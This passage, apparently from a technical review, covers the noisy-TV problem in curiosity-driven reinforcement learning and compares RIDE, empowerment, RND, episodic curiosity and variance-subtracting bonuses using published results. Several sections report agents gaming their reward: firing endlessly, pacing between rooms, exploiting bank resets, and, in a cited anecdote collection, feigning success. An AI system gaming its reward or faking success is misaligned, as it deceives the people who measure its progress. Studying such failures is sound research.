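Suppose φ gives pictures 3 and 7 the same summary. A press that replaces picture 3 with picture 7 then looks exactly like waiting, and the second network can't identify it. To make this press detectable, φ has to give the two pictures different summaries. Any picture can follow any other, so a φ that reveals every change must give all ten pictures different summaries, which means it records which one is on the screen. Given the action "press", the forward model has to predict that record, which is again a random draw from ten.

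A less detailed φ would reduce the problem, but only by doing worse at its training task. Suppose φ sorts the pictures into g groups of equal size and records only the group, giving each group its own unit vector. A press is detectable only if the group changes, which happens in a fraction 1 − 1/g of presses. The forward model's leftover squared error is also 1 − 1/g. Both values rise from 0.5 with two groups to 0.9 with all ten pictures separate. In this example, any increase in the fraction of presses detected adds the same amount to the permanent bonus.

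The argument proves that a bonus remains, but not its size in a real network. In general, the leftover error is half the average squared distance between the summaries of two independently drawn pictures. A network could keep those distances small, which would make the button's bonus small compared with the bonus for an unfamiliar room.

### Two ways out that training doesn't guarantee

If a lamp lit up at every press, φ could use the lamp to identify the action and ignore the picture. φ has to keep information about the picture only when nothing else shows that the press happened.

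Comparing frames could also let φ discard the channel. The agents of Pathak and colleagues, like those in the television maze, receive the three previous images along with the latest one. From this stack, φ could record only that the screen has just changed, which is the same for every channel and which the forward model could predict from the action. The proof that φ must keep the channel therefore holds only when φ receives a single image.

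In practice, the networks don't seem to learn these ways to ignore the noise reliably. The television slowed the maze agents that used inverse-dynamics features, even though they received stacked images. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found the features vulnerable in Mario and Space Invaders, where φ could in principle have recorded "a photograph" without recording which one. In a MountainCar test by Hou and colleagues, agents using these features lost more coverage than agents using any other method.

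### Rewarding the size of the change

Since the trouble comes from predicting the next summary, one could keep the features and drop the prediction. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward the agent for how far its action moves the summary:

bonus = ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ / √N

Here N is the number of times that the agent has been in the new state during the current episode.

The agent no longer earns anything for unpredictability itself, but it still earns reward for pressing the button, because φ still has to tell the pictures apart. If each picture has its own unit vector, every change of picture moves the summary by √2, so without the division by √N the agent earns about 1.41. It earns 1.27 per press on average from the random button, since one press in ten brings back the same picture. It earns 1.41 every time from a light switch that alternates between two pictures, so without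 the counts an ordinary switch is a slightly better trap than a random one.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel added the counts to stop the agent from going back and forth between states. In their tests in a maze of twelve rooms, agents without the counts ended up alternating between two states and visited no more than about ten different states per episode, while the full method reached about 100. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, later repeated the comparison in a similar grid world, and RIDE again failed to learn without its counts.

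For their noisy television, Raileanu and Rocktäschel put a ball in a maze of seven small rooms and let one of the agent's actions change it at random to one of the environment's six colours. RIDE learned the task faster than the other methods. The bonus of Pathak and colleagues did worse than it had without the ball, because the agent was drawn to colours it couldn't predict. This shows the weakness of inverse-dynamics features fairly directly, since the agent's own action changed the ball's colour.

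Raileanu and Rocktäschel explain RIDE's robustness by saying that φ has no incentive to encode what the agent can't influence. That would explain robustness to static, but here the agent does influence the colour. The visit counts are a more likely explanation. An agent that stands still and recolours the ball sees only six different views. After 150 presses, it has seen each about 25 times, and the bonus for another press has fallen to a fifth of its original size. A room that the agent hasn't entered in this episode still earns the full amount. (Recolouring the ball may also have moved the summary less than other actions did. In the same maze without the ball, opening a door earned nearly three times as much as a step forward.)

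A television with thousands of pictures would be a much harder test. Nearly every picture would be new in that episode, so N would stay at 1 and dividing by its square root would change nothing. Henaff and colleagues point out that counts carry no information if every observation is unique, and give the example of a household robot whose camera picks up images on a television screen. RIDE's success with six colours is therefore weak evidence that rewarding impact protects an agent from random results.

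### Rewarding the power to choose

Empowerment is a stricter measure of influence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world", and a random button fails on "reliably". The measure starts from the mutual information between the action A and the next observation S′:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the entropy of the next observation when the action is unknown, and H(S′ | A) is the entropy that remains once the action is known. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S′) that the agent can reach by choosing how often it takes each action.

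Suppose picture 3 is showing, and the agent presses or waits with equal probability. Picture 3 will be showing at the next step with probability 0.55, because half the time the agent waits, and a press can also bring it back. Each of the other nine pictures has a probability of 0.05. With logarithms to base 2, H(S′) is 2.42 bits. If the agent waits, no uncertainty remains, and if it presses, log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits remain, so H(S′ | A) is the average of the two, 1.66 bits. The difference between H(S′) and H(S′ | A) is 0.76 bits. The best mix of actions, pressing about 46% of the time, barely raises it.

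A perfect forward model's surprisal, by contrast, is 3.32 bits at every press. Adding pictures widens the gap. With a thousand, surprisal is nearly 10 bits per press, but the mutual information can't exceed 1 bit because the agent has only two actions.

The maximum in the definition matters more when many actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, only one of which has a different effect from the rest. If all the actions are equally likely, the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the agent can choose between two different effects.

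Empowerment and surprisal differ most for a remote that works reliably. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two extremes of empowerment as zero bits if actions do nothing and log₂ N bits if the agent can bring about any of N distinguishable states. A remote with ten buttons, each of which always shows its own picture, therefore provides 3.32 bits of empowerment, but the pictures have zero surprisal once the agent has learned the buttons.

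| Device | Surprisal per step or press, perfect model (bits) | RIDE's bonus per step or press, without counts | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen that shows a random picture at every step, whatever the agent does | 3.32 | 0, if φ ignores the screen | 0 |
| One button that shows a random picture | 3.32 | 1.27 | 0.76 |
| Switch that alternates between two pictures | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ten buttons, each with its own picture | 0 | 1.41, if the picture changes each time | 3.32 |

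Surprisal rewards the randomness that remains in an outcome once the action is known, which empowerment subtracts. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) proved in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that surprisal rewards this randomness even when the learner is ideal.

Empowerment can't readily replace a curiosity bonus, though. It scores a state by what the agent could do there, even if the agent does none of it. Salge and colleagues say that it is not designed for exploration, and that an agent seeking it can stay in a place with many options while knowing little about the rest of the world. Such an agent has little reason to stay by the random button, but it might well stay by the remote with ten working buttons.

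### What "controllable" has to mean

The same formula shows why inverse-dynamics features let the noise through. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(A) − H(A | S′), which is how much the outcome reveals about the action. The encoder learns to preserve this information, which is 0.76 bits for the random button. But it does so by recording the picture, which adds 3.32 bits of randomness to the features with each press, and the task of identifying actions doesn't penalise this.

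Burda and colleagues' intuition is that the features capture what is under the agent's "immediate control". That phrase is ambiguous for the random button, because the agent controls whether the picture changes but not which picture comes next. For a filter to work, "controllable" has to mean that the agent can choose the outcome, not just cause one. A summary that recorded only whether the picture had changed would nearly meet this standard. The forward model would still be wrong on the one press in ten that repeats a picture, but the leftover squared error would fall from 0.9 to 0.18, even if "changed" and "unchanged" were as far apart as two pictures had been.

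Whether an agent can choose an outcome also depends on how many steps it has. To get picture 7 from the random button, it can keep pressing until picture 7 appears and then wait. Twenty-two presses are enough about 90% of the time. Over that many steps, an agent that reacts to what it sees has nearly full control of the screen, even though it can't control which picture each press brings. Most calculations of empowerment exclude this kind of control because they fix the sequence of actions in advance. For a curiosity bonus based on predictions one step ahead, the relevant control is the ability to choose the outcome in one step.

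A filter that dropped everything the agent can't yet choose would also drop a remote with ten working buttons, because that remote looks much like a random one until the agent has learned what each button does. The agent would then lose the bonus for learning to use it. To tell the two remotes apart, the agent has to press the same button several times and see whether the same picture comes back.

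## Do agents find such actions in ordinary games?

Between 2018 and 2021, three research teams each reported a curious agent that kept repeating a hard-to-predict action in a game to which nobody had added a television. Only one of these cases clearly involves true randomness. In the other two, the forward model may just have lacked the information or memory to predict what came next.

### The agent that kept firing

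Savinov and colleagues trained agents in DeepMind Lab, a simulator of first-person 3D mazes. Each two-minute episode had a new maze layout and new wall textures. The agent earned 10 points each time it reached the goal, then restarted from another random spot. It had nine actions, eight for moving and turning and one for firing. These were the simulator's standard set, so the team had not chosen them to cause problems for the agent.

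One agent earned a prediction-error bonus based on inverse-dynamics features. In the two harder versions of the task, the team saw it fire until it ran out of ammunition.

Firing wasted time, but the bonus helped enough that the agent did no worse at the task than an agent without one. In the version where the goal was never in the starting room, the agent with the bonus averaged 11.2 points per episode, or about one visit to the goal. The agent without a bonus averaged 8.6, a difference well within the variation between runs. In the version with doors, the averages were 2.7 with the bonus and 1.5 without it.

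The damage was much clearer when the team removed the goal's reward and measured coverage alone. They divided the maze into square cells and scored each agent in proportion to the number of cells it entered in an episode. For comparison, they ran an agent with no reward, which had nothing to learn from and so moved more or less at random. They also ran an agent whose reward was the coverage score itself, computed from its true coordinates. Each figure is an average over 30 runs.

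| Agent | Coverage with the fire action | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 191 | 217 |
| Prediction-error bonus | 72 | 87 |
| Reward for entering new cells | 796 | 795 |

With the fire action available, the curious agent covered well under half as much of the maze as the agent with no reward. Its coverage rose early in training and then fell, as one would expect if the maze became familiar while firing kept producing prediction errors. Savinov and colleagues worried that in real tasks, an agent's coverage could start to fall before it had reached the goal even once.

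Firing was probably not the main reason the curious agent covered less than the agent with no reward. If it were, removing it should have closed most of the gap, but the curious agent's coverage rose only from 38% to 40% of the other agent's. Both agents gained a little, perhaps just because neither could waste steps on firing any more.

Judging by the videos, the curious agent instead tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. The team guesses that turning there changes the view the most, which makes the next view harder to predict, but they didn't test this, for example by making the walls plain. The results do show that the agent could fail without firing. When it lost one source of prediction errors, it apparently found another, so a designer could not have fixed it by removing the firing action.

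A textured wall is not random, because it looks the same for the whole episode. An agent that has turned left and back again has already seen what another left turn will show. But a forward model that predicts from only the latest view can't use that experience, and the next episode has new textures. *Remember to be Curious* (2026), a study of exploration in static indoor scenes, concluded that curiosity needs a forward model with persistent memory.

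Another experiment by Savinov and colleagues fits this explanation. In a VizDoom maze that stayed the same from one episode to the next, an agent with the same kind of bonus quickly learned to reach the goal every time. The forward model had many chances to learn what each wall of that maze looked like. The comparison is loose, because the VizDoom agent was also rewarded for reaching the goal and had no fire action.

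Savinov and colleagues don't say how much of the difficulty in predicting the result of firing came from random events and how much from the limits of the model or its observations. Missing information probably contributed. The team had removed the on-screen display, so if nothing else in the view showed how much ammunition was left, the model could not have known whether the next shot would fire. Firing was also a milder trap than a television, because the agent had limited ammunition and could not keep firing for the whole episode.

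### A getaway car that kept leaving the maze

In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. The car can leave a maze at the side of the screen, and whenever it leaves or enters one, the game moves the banks to new positions. The player can also drop dynamite to destroy police cars.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed the problem in gameplay videos from earlier work on inverse-dynamics features. An agent that earned only a curiosity bonus kept going in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite. Its forward model could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode, so both actions kept producing a bonus.

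The score concealed the failure. A bank sometimes reappeared right on top of the car, which earned the agent points without any driving. To find out whether the agent was exploring, Mavor-Parker and colleagues counted how many pixels of the maze the car crossed in an average episode. As the game score rose, this coverage fell sharply. When they changed the bonus to discount errors that the model expected to be unavoidable, the car covered more of the maze but scored poorly. Anyone who judged exploration by score would have preferred the trapped agent. (They ran each agent only three times.)

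Jarrett and colleagues later tested another prediction-error bonus in Bank Heist. Their agent's score stalled almost immediately, with or without a task reward, and they blamed the same traps. They may well be right, but they measured only the score, which had gone up when Mavor-Parker and colleagues' agent fell into the trap. The score in this game therefore doesn't reliably show whether an agent is stuck.

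The bank positions may not be strictly random. Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe the resets as random, but they also call Atari games "famously deterministic". If Bank Heist is deterministic too, it must compute the new positions from something in its memory that the screen doesn't show. An agent that repeated exactly the same actions from the start of the game would then find the banks in the same places. But a curious agent would still get the bonus, as with the shuffled deck of cards, because it can't see what determines the outcome.

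### Walking back and forth between two rooms

The clearest case of true randomness comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards. The randomness was added to the original game through "sticky actions", a common setting in Atari research that makes the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its latest one. Researchers use sticky actions to stop agents from succeeding by memorising one fixed sequence of moves, not to attract curious agents.

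In October 2018, Burda and colleagues compared two bonuses using sticky actions, where the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. One agent received a random network distillation (RND) bonus, which measures the error in predicting a fixed random network's output on the observation the agent has just received. The other received an ordinary prediction-error bonus, and the agents were otherwise identical. The team expected similar results except where the agent with the prediction-error bonus could exploit randomness in the game.

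By the end of training, that agent was going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, its forward model couldn't predict whether one more step would take it into the next room, because the game might repeat the agent's previous action instead.

Sticky actions affect the whole game, but the agent chose the boundary because a repeated action there can determine which room fills the screen. In the middle of a room, a repeated action usually moves the character a little differently from what the agent intended, and most of the picture stays the same.

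A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size of the bonus. Suppose that the agent's latest choice would take it into the next room but its previous action would not. It then crosses with probability 0.75 and stays with probability 0.25. If each room has its own unit vector, the best prediction is 0.75 for the new room and 0.25 for the old one. The leftover squared error is

0.75 × (0.25² + 0.25²) + 0.25 × (0.75² + 0.75²) = 0.375

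A fair coin flip would leave 0.5, so this boundary gives three quarters as much bonus as a coin. The agent has to keep changing direction to collect the bonus, because if it walks straight on, the repeated action is the same as the chosen one and nothing is uncertain.

This case falls between state noise and action-triggered noise. The game repeats actions at random, equally often whatever the agent does. The agent can't cause more repeats, but it can go where they most affect what it sees.

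The agent's final score in Montezuma's Revenge was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent without a bonus and 8,152 for the RND agent. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!. In Private Eye, the agent scored 33, against 105 without a bonus. In Pitfall!, both scored 0, so any problem would show only in the agent's behaviour. But sticky actions did not ruin the bonus in Venture, another game with sparse rewards, where the agent scored 1,712 with the bonus and 0 without it.

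Jarrett and colleagues ran their prediction-error agent in Montezuma's Revenge with and without sticky actions, and counted the rooms it discovered over its lifetime. It explored well without sticky actions. When they were turned on and there was no task reward, it stopped making progress almost immediately, and adding the task reward helped only marginally. The game was otherwise the same, so the added randomness very probably caused the failure. They ran three agents in each condition and don't say whether any of them went back and forth between rooms.

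An agent that keeps repeating an action is not necessarily caught in this kind of trap. Burda and colleagues noticed that their RND agent, once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get, often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. RND doesn't involve predicting the result of an action, so the agent earns nothing just because a result is unpredictable. The team suggested that the agent does this because such dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in its experience.

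### Why had the earlier study not seen it?

Two months before the room-crossing report, Burda and colleagues wrote that they had not observed the effect in their experiments on games, which included 48 Atari games. This is weaker evidence that the problem is rare than the number of games suggests, because they judged the Atari agents mainly by game score, which they acknowledged is only a proxy for exploration. The trapped agent in Bank Heist, for example, would have looked successful by that measure.

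Low scores were just as hard to interpret. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues said that this can happen when the score has little to do with exploring, or when the agent explores inefficiently. A trapped agent would explore inefficiently, but the score alone can't show whether an agent was trapped.

One experiment did end with random images. A curious agent was trained to control both paddles in two-player Pong, and its rallies kept getting longer until the emulator broke down. The screen began to cycle randomly through background colours, and the game stopped responding to the agent's actions. This is probably not couch-potato behaviour, because the rallies were already growing before the colours began to change, and the agent had no control over the game once they did.

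The 2018 statement is therefore weak evidence that ordinary games lack such actions. The later cases don't show how common these actions are either, because researchers picked those cases after noticing something odd. To estimate that, someone would have to measure coverage in many games and watch what the agents do when it falls.

### Robots and software

Reports from outside games are harder to find. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning, most of them first-hand. The nearest match is an account of agents that sought out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game. These agents changed what they saw through their own actions, but Dharna and colleagues describe the hallucinations as a way to feign success, which is different from seeking surprise.

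The collection also includes a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon to hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent earned points from the game and had learned to time its circles to the targets' return. This looks much like changing channels, but it differs because the agent was rewarded for something it could predict.

The lack of a matching case in a collection of anecdotes doesn't show that robots or software agents are immune. The behaviour also requires a bonus for surprise, which many systems don't have. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warned in 2021 that erratic behaviour from a curious agent could be dangerous in a robot, and that a curious recommender system might find some unintended behaviour rewarding in the way that a noisy TV is. They had not observed either problem, but presented both as risks to test for before deployment.

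## Does remembering what has been seen stop the behaviour?

The agents that got stuck in these games earned a bonus for failing to predict what came next. An agent can instead compare each observation with what it has seen before and earn a bonus if the observation is unfamiliar. It can't predict which of the ten random pictures the button will show next, but all ten soon become familiar, so the bonus should fade just as it does in a corridor. How fast it fades depends on how many different pictures the button can show.

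### Ten pictures or fifty thousand

The simplest way to measure familiarity is to count how many times the agent has visited a state. Burda and colleagues mention two formulas from earlier work that use this count, n: 1/n and 1/√n. Under the second, the n-th sight of a picture would earn a reward of c/√n, where c is a constant.

After 1,000 presses with ten pictures, the agent has seen each picture about 100 times, so the next press earns a bonus of about c/10. With 50,000 pictures, about 990 of the first 1,000 presses show a new picture, and the next press still earns almost the full c. The bonus would fall to c/10 only after about five million presses.

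By contrast, adding pictures beyond ten barely changed the squared-error bonus.

In the earlier example of a goal 100 steps away, walking to the goal is worth about 0.37 after discounting. Each extra press delays the walk by one step, which reduces that value by 1%, or 0.0037. If c is 0.01 after weighting, the fading bonus no longer makes up for the delay once the agent has seen each picture about seven times. That takes about 70 presses with ten pictures and about 350,000 presses with 50,000 pictures. With a prediction-error bonus of the same weight, an agent in front of the ten pictures would never have a reason to stop.

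Because camera images hardly ever repeat exactly, researchers have looked for bonuses that behave like counts but also treat similar images as familiar.

### Random network distillation

RND, the bonus that worked well in Montezuma's Revenge, uses two neural networks. The first, the target network f, has random weights that never change. It turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The second, the predictor f̂, receives the same observation and learns to produce the same list. The bonus is the squared difference:

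bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here x is the observation the agent has just received. A forward model has to predict a picture before it appears, while RND's predictor receives the picture as input. Picture 7 always produces the same list, so the predictor can learn that list even if picture 7 appears at random.

In its post about RND, OpenAI named three sources of prediction error:

1. The predictor has seen few similar examples.
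2. The thing it has to predict is random.
3. The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple for what it has to learn.

Only the first is a sign of novelty, and according to the post, the other two cause the noisy-TV problem. RND avoids the second because the target network always gives the same output for the same observation. It avoids the third because the predictor has the same inputs and architecture as the target, so some setting of its weights would match the target exactly. The post concluded that these choices make RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

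The research paper makes the narrower claim that RND removes the second and third sources. It also lists a fourth, that training may fail to find the best predictor even when one exists, and RND does not address this.

Burda and colleagues also considered the opposite worry, that training might work too well. If the predictor learned to match the target on all images, even ones it had never seen, nothing would earn a bonus. To test this, they trained a predictor on many handwritten 0s and a varying number of examples of one other digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error was high when the predictor had seen few examples of that digit and fell as it saw more.

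As a measure of novelty should, RND gives a bonus for an unfamiliar kind of picture until its predictor has had enough practice with similar ones. A television with an endless supply of dissimilar pictures could therefore keep producing bonuses. These bonuses come from the first source of error, too little practice with similar pictures, which RND keeps on purpose. RND should not get stuck on a coin flip or a television with ten channels, and it did well at the boundary between two familiar rooms where the prediction-error agent got stuck. However, the post's own example of a trap was a television playing static, which practically never repeats.

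### Noise that never repeats

Le, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Surprise*, tested RND against noise that the agent triggers. Their agent searches a 3D maze with a random layout for a red box that gives a reward of +1. It can turn, move forward, or watch a television it carries, which shows a new image of white noise each time it chooses to watch.

RND did worse than no bonus. The agent without a bonus averaged a task reward of about 0.85 over five runs. Le and colleagues' own method reached about 0.9, which they put at around 25% better than RND, so RND must have reached roughly 0.72. They also compared the bonuses given at seven moments in an episode: two showing noise, three ordinary walls and two the red box. RND's bonus was highest for the noise.

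The training settings for RND had been tuned, so careless tuning is an unlikely explanation for its poor performance. However, the rescaled bonus had the same weight as the task reward, and a smaller weight might have done less harm. The maze was also easy enough for an agent with no bonus to do well, so extra exploration could help little. RND has also failed when an action brings up photographs from a large set, so the problem isn't limited to pure noise.

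As a remedy, Le and colleagues added a memory that stores surprises instead of observations. RND computes its error as a list of numbers, then reduces the list to a single bonus. They trained another network to reproduce that list, with help from a memory of earlier errors in the same episode, and rewarded the agent only for the part this network failed to reproduce. The agent therefore earns little from a familiar kind of error, even a large one.

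The agent watched television less often, although noise still earned its largest bonus. Le and colleagues suspect that the extra network works here partly by copying its input to its output, which it can do even with noise it hasn't seen before. If so, the improvement doesn't come entirely from memory. When they replaced the network with a count of similar errors, white noise still earned a high bonus, as expected if no two errors are alike. Copying can't be the whole solution either, because a network that copied everything perfectly would leave no bonus for the red box.

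### Choosing what to remember

Another option is to keep the noise out of RND's input. In their grid, where one half shows fixed patterns and the other half shows new random pixels at every visit, Bhaskara and Wang compared a version of RND that received the pixels with one that received only the agent's row and column.

| Bonus | Time in the learnable half, last 5,000 steps | Final error on the fixed patterns |
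|---|---|---|
| RND on the pixels | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| RND on the agent's position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 42.6% | 2.35 |

With 200 binary pixels there are about 10⁶⁰ possible patterns, so the agent would never see one twice in 35,000 steps. With RND on the pixels, the agent almost stopped visiting the learnable half. With RND on the position, it divided its time about evenly between the halves, since there are only 900 cells to become familiar with, half on each side. The agent had no separate action for producing noise and got new noise by moving from cell to cell, but the comparison still isolates the effect of RND's input, because nothing else differed between the two versions.

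Using position solves the problem here because the designer already knows that the pixels don't matter. But it would also make RND miss anything new that happens in a familiar place, such as a door opening, and it doesn't direct the agent towards what it can learn. Bhaskara and Wang's agent still spent nearly half its time among random pixels, because a cell full of noise is as new on the first visit as any other cell.

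More recently, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a milder version of the trap. The test used a maze of four rooms with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In one of the other two rooms, the agent's observation included an extra number that changed at random at every step. The agent could choose to enter this room and stay there, but it couldn't influence the number, so this is state noise rather than action-triggered noise.

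The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as an agent trained by a different method to head for states that resemble the goal. It continued to do so after it had found the goal. But its success rate fell only from 90% to about 80%, so the noise usually delayed the agent without stopping it from reaching the goal.

Bastankhah and colleagues compared RND with another method, not with RND in a maze without noise. The other method might have visited that room less even without the noise, so the two- to fourfold difference does not measure the effect of the noise alone.

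The coverage figures count each combination of place and noise level as a separate cell, so the noise increased the number of cells from 121 to 371. An agent could therefore raise its coverage by standing still in the noisy room. RND covered 91% with the noise and 82% without it, but this doesn't necessarily mean it explored more of the maze. The other method covered only 36% and reached the goal more often than RND.

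### How many steps away is a new channel?

Savinov and colleagues proposed a different test of novelty, called episodic curiosity, which rewards an observation only if the agent would need more than a few steps to reach it from those already in its memory. A new TV channel may look unlike anything the agent has seen, but it should earn no reward because the agent can reach it from the previous view with one press.

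The agent can't look up these distances, so a neural network has to learn to estimate them. Savinov and colleagues trained it on pairs of observations from the same episode. They labelled pairs at most a few steps apart (five in their standard setting) as "near" and pairs much further apart as "far", and left out those in between to make the distinction clearer. Given any two observations, the trained network outputs a number between 0 (far) and 1 (near).

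At each step, the method then works as follows:

1. The network compares the new observation with each of up to 200 observations in memory.
2. The method takes the 90th percentile of the results, C, as its measure of how close the observation is to what the agent already knows.
3. The agent receives the bonus α(0.5 − C), where α sets the scale.
4. If the bonus is positive, the observation goes into memory. When the memory is full, it replaces a random entry.

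The memory starts empty in every episode. The agent gains about 0.5α in a place far from everything in memory, where C is near 0, and loses about 0.5α in a familiar place, where C is near 1. It therefore loses reward by running in circles.

In principle, the method should use the largest of the comparisons, because one nearby memory is enough to make an observation reachable. Savinov and colleagues found that the maximum was too sensitive to the network's occasional mistakes, so they used the 90th percentile instead. About 20 memories out of 200 then have to be nearby before the bonus disappears, so an agent in a new place could collect around 20 bonuses there. If the network estimated distances perfectly, changing the television's channels would earn the agent no more than standing still.

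That argument doesn't depend on how many channels there are. In their post for general readers, Savinov and Lillicrap gave a different reason for expecting the method to work. They assumed "a limited number of channels", all of which end up in memory after a while, so that the television stops being attractive. This counting argument fails for a television with endless channels. What the network learns determines which argument better describes the method.

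The method worked well without a television. The episodic agent did not keep firing in the DeepMind Lab mazes where the prediction-error agent did. With no task reward, it scored 475 for coverage, about two and a half times the score of the agent with no reward at all.

### A television in the corner of the view

Savinov and colleagues then added a television to the agent's view, where it filled the lower right quarter wherever the agent went in the mazes. In three versions, an extra action replaced the image with a random one from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal pictures. In a fourth, the television showed new noise at every step, whatever the agent did. In a fifth, the noise changed only when the agent used the extra action.

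The experiment compared five agents. One had no bonus, and one had a prediction-error bonus with inverse-dynamics features. Two used episodic curiosity, one with a distance network trained beforehand on random movement and the other with a distance network trained alongside the agent. The fifth received a bonus for entering new parts of the maze, calculated from its true coordinates so that no picture could affect it. The scores are averages over 30 runs, and each visit to the goal is worth 10 points.

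When the goal could be in the room where the agent started, the scores were:

| Agent | 3 pictures | 10 pictures | 30 pictures | Constant noise | Noise on demand | No television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 11.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 27.0 |
| Prediction-error bonus | 10.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 23.8 |
| Episodic, network trained beforehand | 19.8 | 15.3 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 14.8 | 26.2 |
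| Episodic, network trained along the way | 24.3 | 26.6 | 18.5 | 28.2 | 18.9 | 41.6 |
| Reward for new cells | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

When the goal was never in the starting room, they were:

| Agent | 3 pictures | 10 pictures | 30 pictures | Constant noise | Noise on demand | No television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| Prediction-error bonus | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 11.2 |
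| Episodic, network trained beforehand | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 24.7 |
| Episodic, network trained along the way | 20.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| Reward for new cells | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 | 54.3 |

Both episodic agents did better than the prediction-error agent with every kind of television, but their own scores still fell a lot, by up to about 70%.

Much of the loss was not caused by curiosity. In the easier maze, the agent with no bonus lost more than half its score, and even the agent rewarded for new cells lost about a third of its score in each maze. The television hid a quarter of the view, and the agents had to learn to act on images that were partly irrelevant. In the easier maze, the prediction-error agent lost about the same proportion of its score as the agent with no bonus, so its fall from 23.8 is not good evidence of couch-potato behaviour.

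Comparing those two agents is more informative. The prediction-error bonus helped slightly in the harder maze when there was no television. With a television, the agent with the bonus scored lower than the agent without it in all ten comparisons. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the pattern suggests that the bonus itself did some harm.

Control over the noise made no measurable difference to the prediction-error agent. It scored 7.7 with constant noise and 7.6 with noise on demand in the easier maze, and 6.0 and 5.7 in the harder one. This is surprising because inverse-dynamics features should filter out constant noise but not noise on demand, and Jarrett and colleagues' agent got stuck much faster when it could produce the noise itself. The scores may have been too low to show a difference, at less than one visit to the goal per episode.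 Constant noise also changed at every step, while noise on demand stayed still between presses, so the amount of noise differed between the two conditions.

The episodic agents did worse when they controlled the noise, although the method was supposed to protect them. The score of the version trained during the run fell from 28.2 to 18.9 in the easier maze and from 26.0 to 12.5 in the harder one. The agent rewarded for new cells scored about the same with or without control of the noise, so the extra action can't have made the mazes much harder.

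Savinov and colleagues don't explain this difference, but it may come from how the distance network learns. With constant noise, any two views have different patterns, so the pattern doesn't indicate how far apart they are. With noise on demand, the pattern stays the same until the next press. If an agent picks evenly among ten actions, the pattern lasts three steps with a probability of 0.73 and fifty steps with a probability of about 0.005. Two views with the same pattern are therefore probably near each other, and two views with different patterns are more likely to be far apart. A network trained to distinguish near from far would probably learn to use this clue. A press could then make a familiar place seem further away than it is, and earn the agent a bonus for staying there.

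The animal pictures would provide the same clue. With more pictures, a press would be less likely to bring back one already in memory for that place, which fits the fall in the first episodic agent's score from 19.8 with three pictures to 13.1 with thirty. But the agent did slightly better with noise on demand, where the number of patterns is practically unlimited, than with thirty pictures. Perhaps the network is worse at telling patterns of noise apart than pictures of different animals.

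Savinov and colleagues could have tested this by counting how often each agent changed the television's channel, or by measuring the bonus just after a change, but they published only scores and videos. They write that the videos show the episodic agent still exploring the maze reasonably well, so however much the television hurt its performance, the agent did not spend all its time changing channels.

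## Does rewarding only what can be learned stop the behaviour?

RND and episodic memory both struggled when an action could keep bringing up new images. Four other bonuses are designed to reward only what the agent's forward model can still learn. Such a bonus fades once more practice no longer improves the model's predictions, even if the model hasn't seen every image. Each of the four has coped with action-triggered noise in at least one test, but two did badly when other researchers tested them.

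### Subtracting the noise

As a simple remedy, the agent can estimate how large an error to expect from randomness and subtract that from the bonus. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, do this with a forward model that has two sets of outputs. For each number in the next observation, one output gives the expected value, μ, and the other gives the expected variance, σ². Then

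bonus = ‖next observation − μ‖² − η × (sum of the predicted variances)

where η sets how much to subtract.

For the button with ten random pictures, the best prediction leaves a squared error of 0.9 at every press. The variances also add up to 0.9, so with η = 1 the bonus is zero. Before the network has learned to predict any variance, however, the bonus is nearly as large as the error.

Nobody gives the network the true variances. It learns them from its own errors by minimising, for each number it predicts,

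error² / σ² + λ ln σ²

A larger σ² makes the first term smaller and the second larger, so predicting a high variance pays off only where the errors really are large. If the average squared error is V, the best choice is σ² = V/λ. The average bonus that remains is therefore

V(1 − η/λ)

When η/λ is below 1, the agent keeps getting reward from noise indefinitely. At 1, noise gives no reward on average, and above 1 the agent loses reward by pressing the button.

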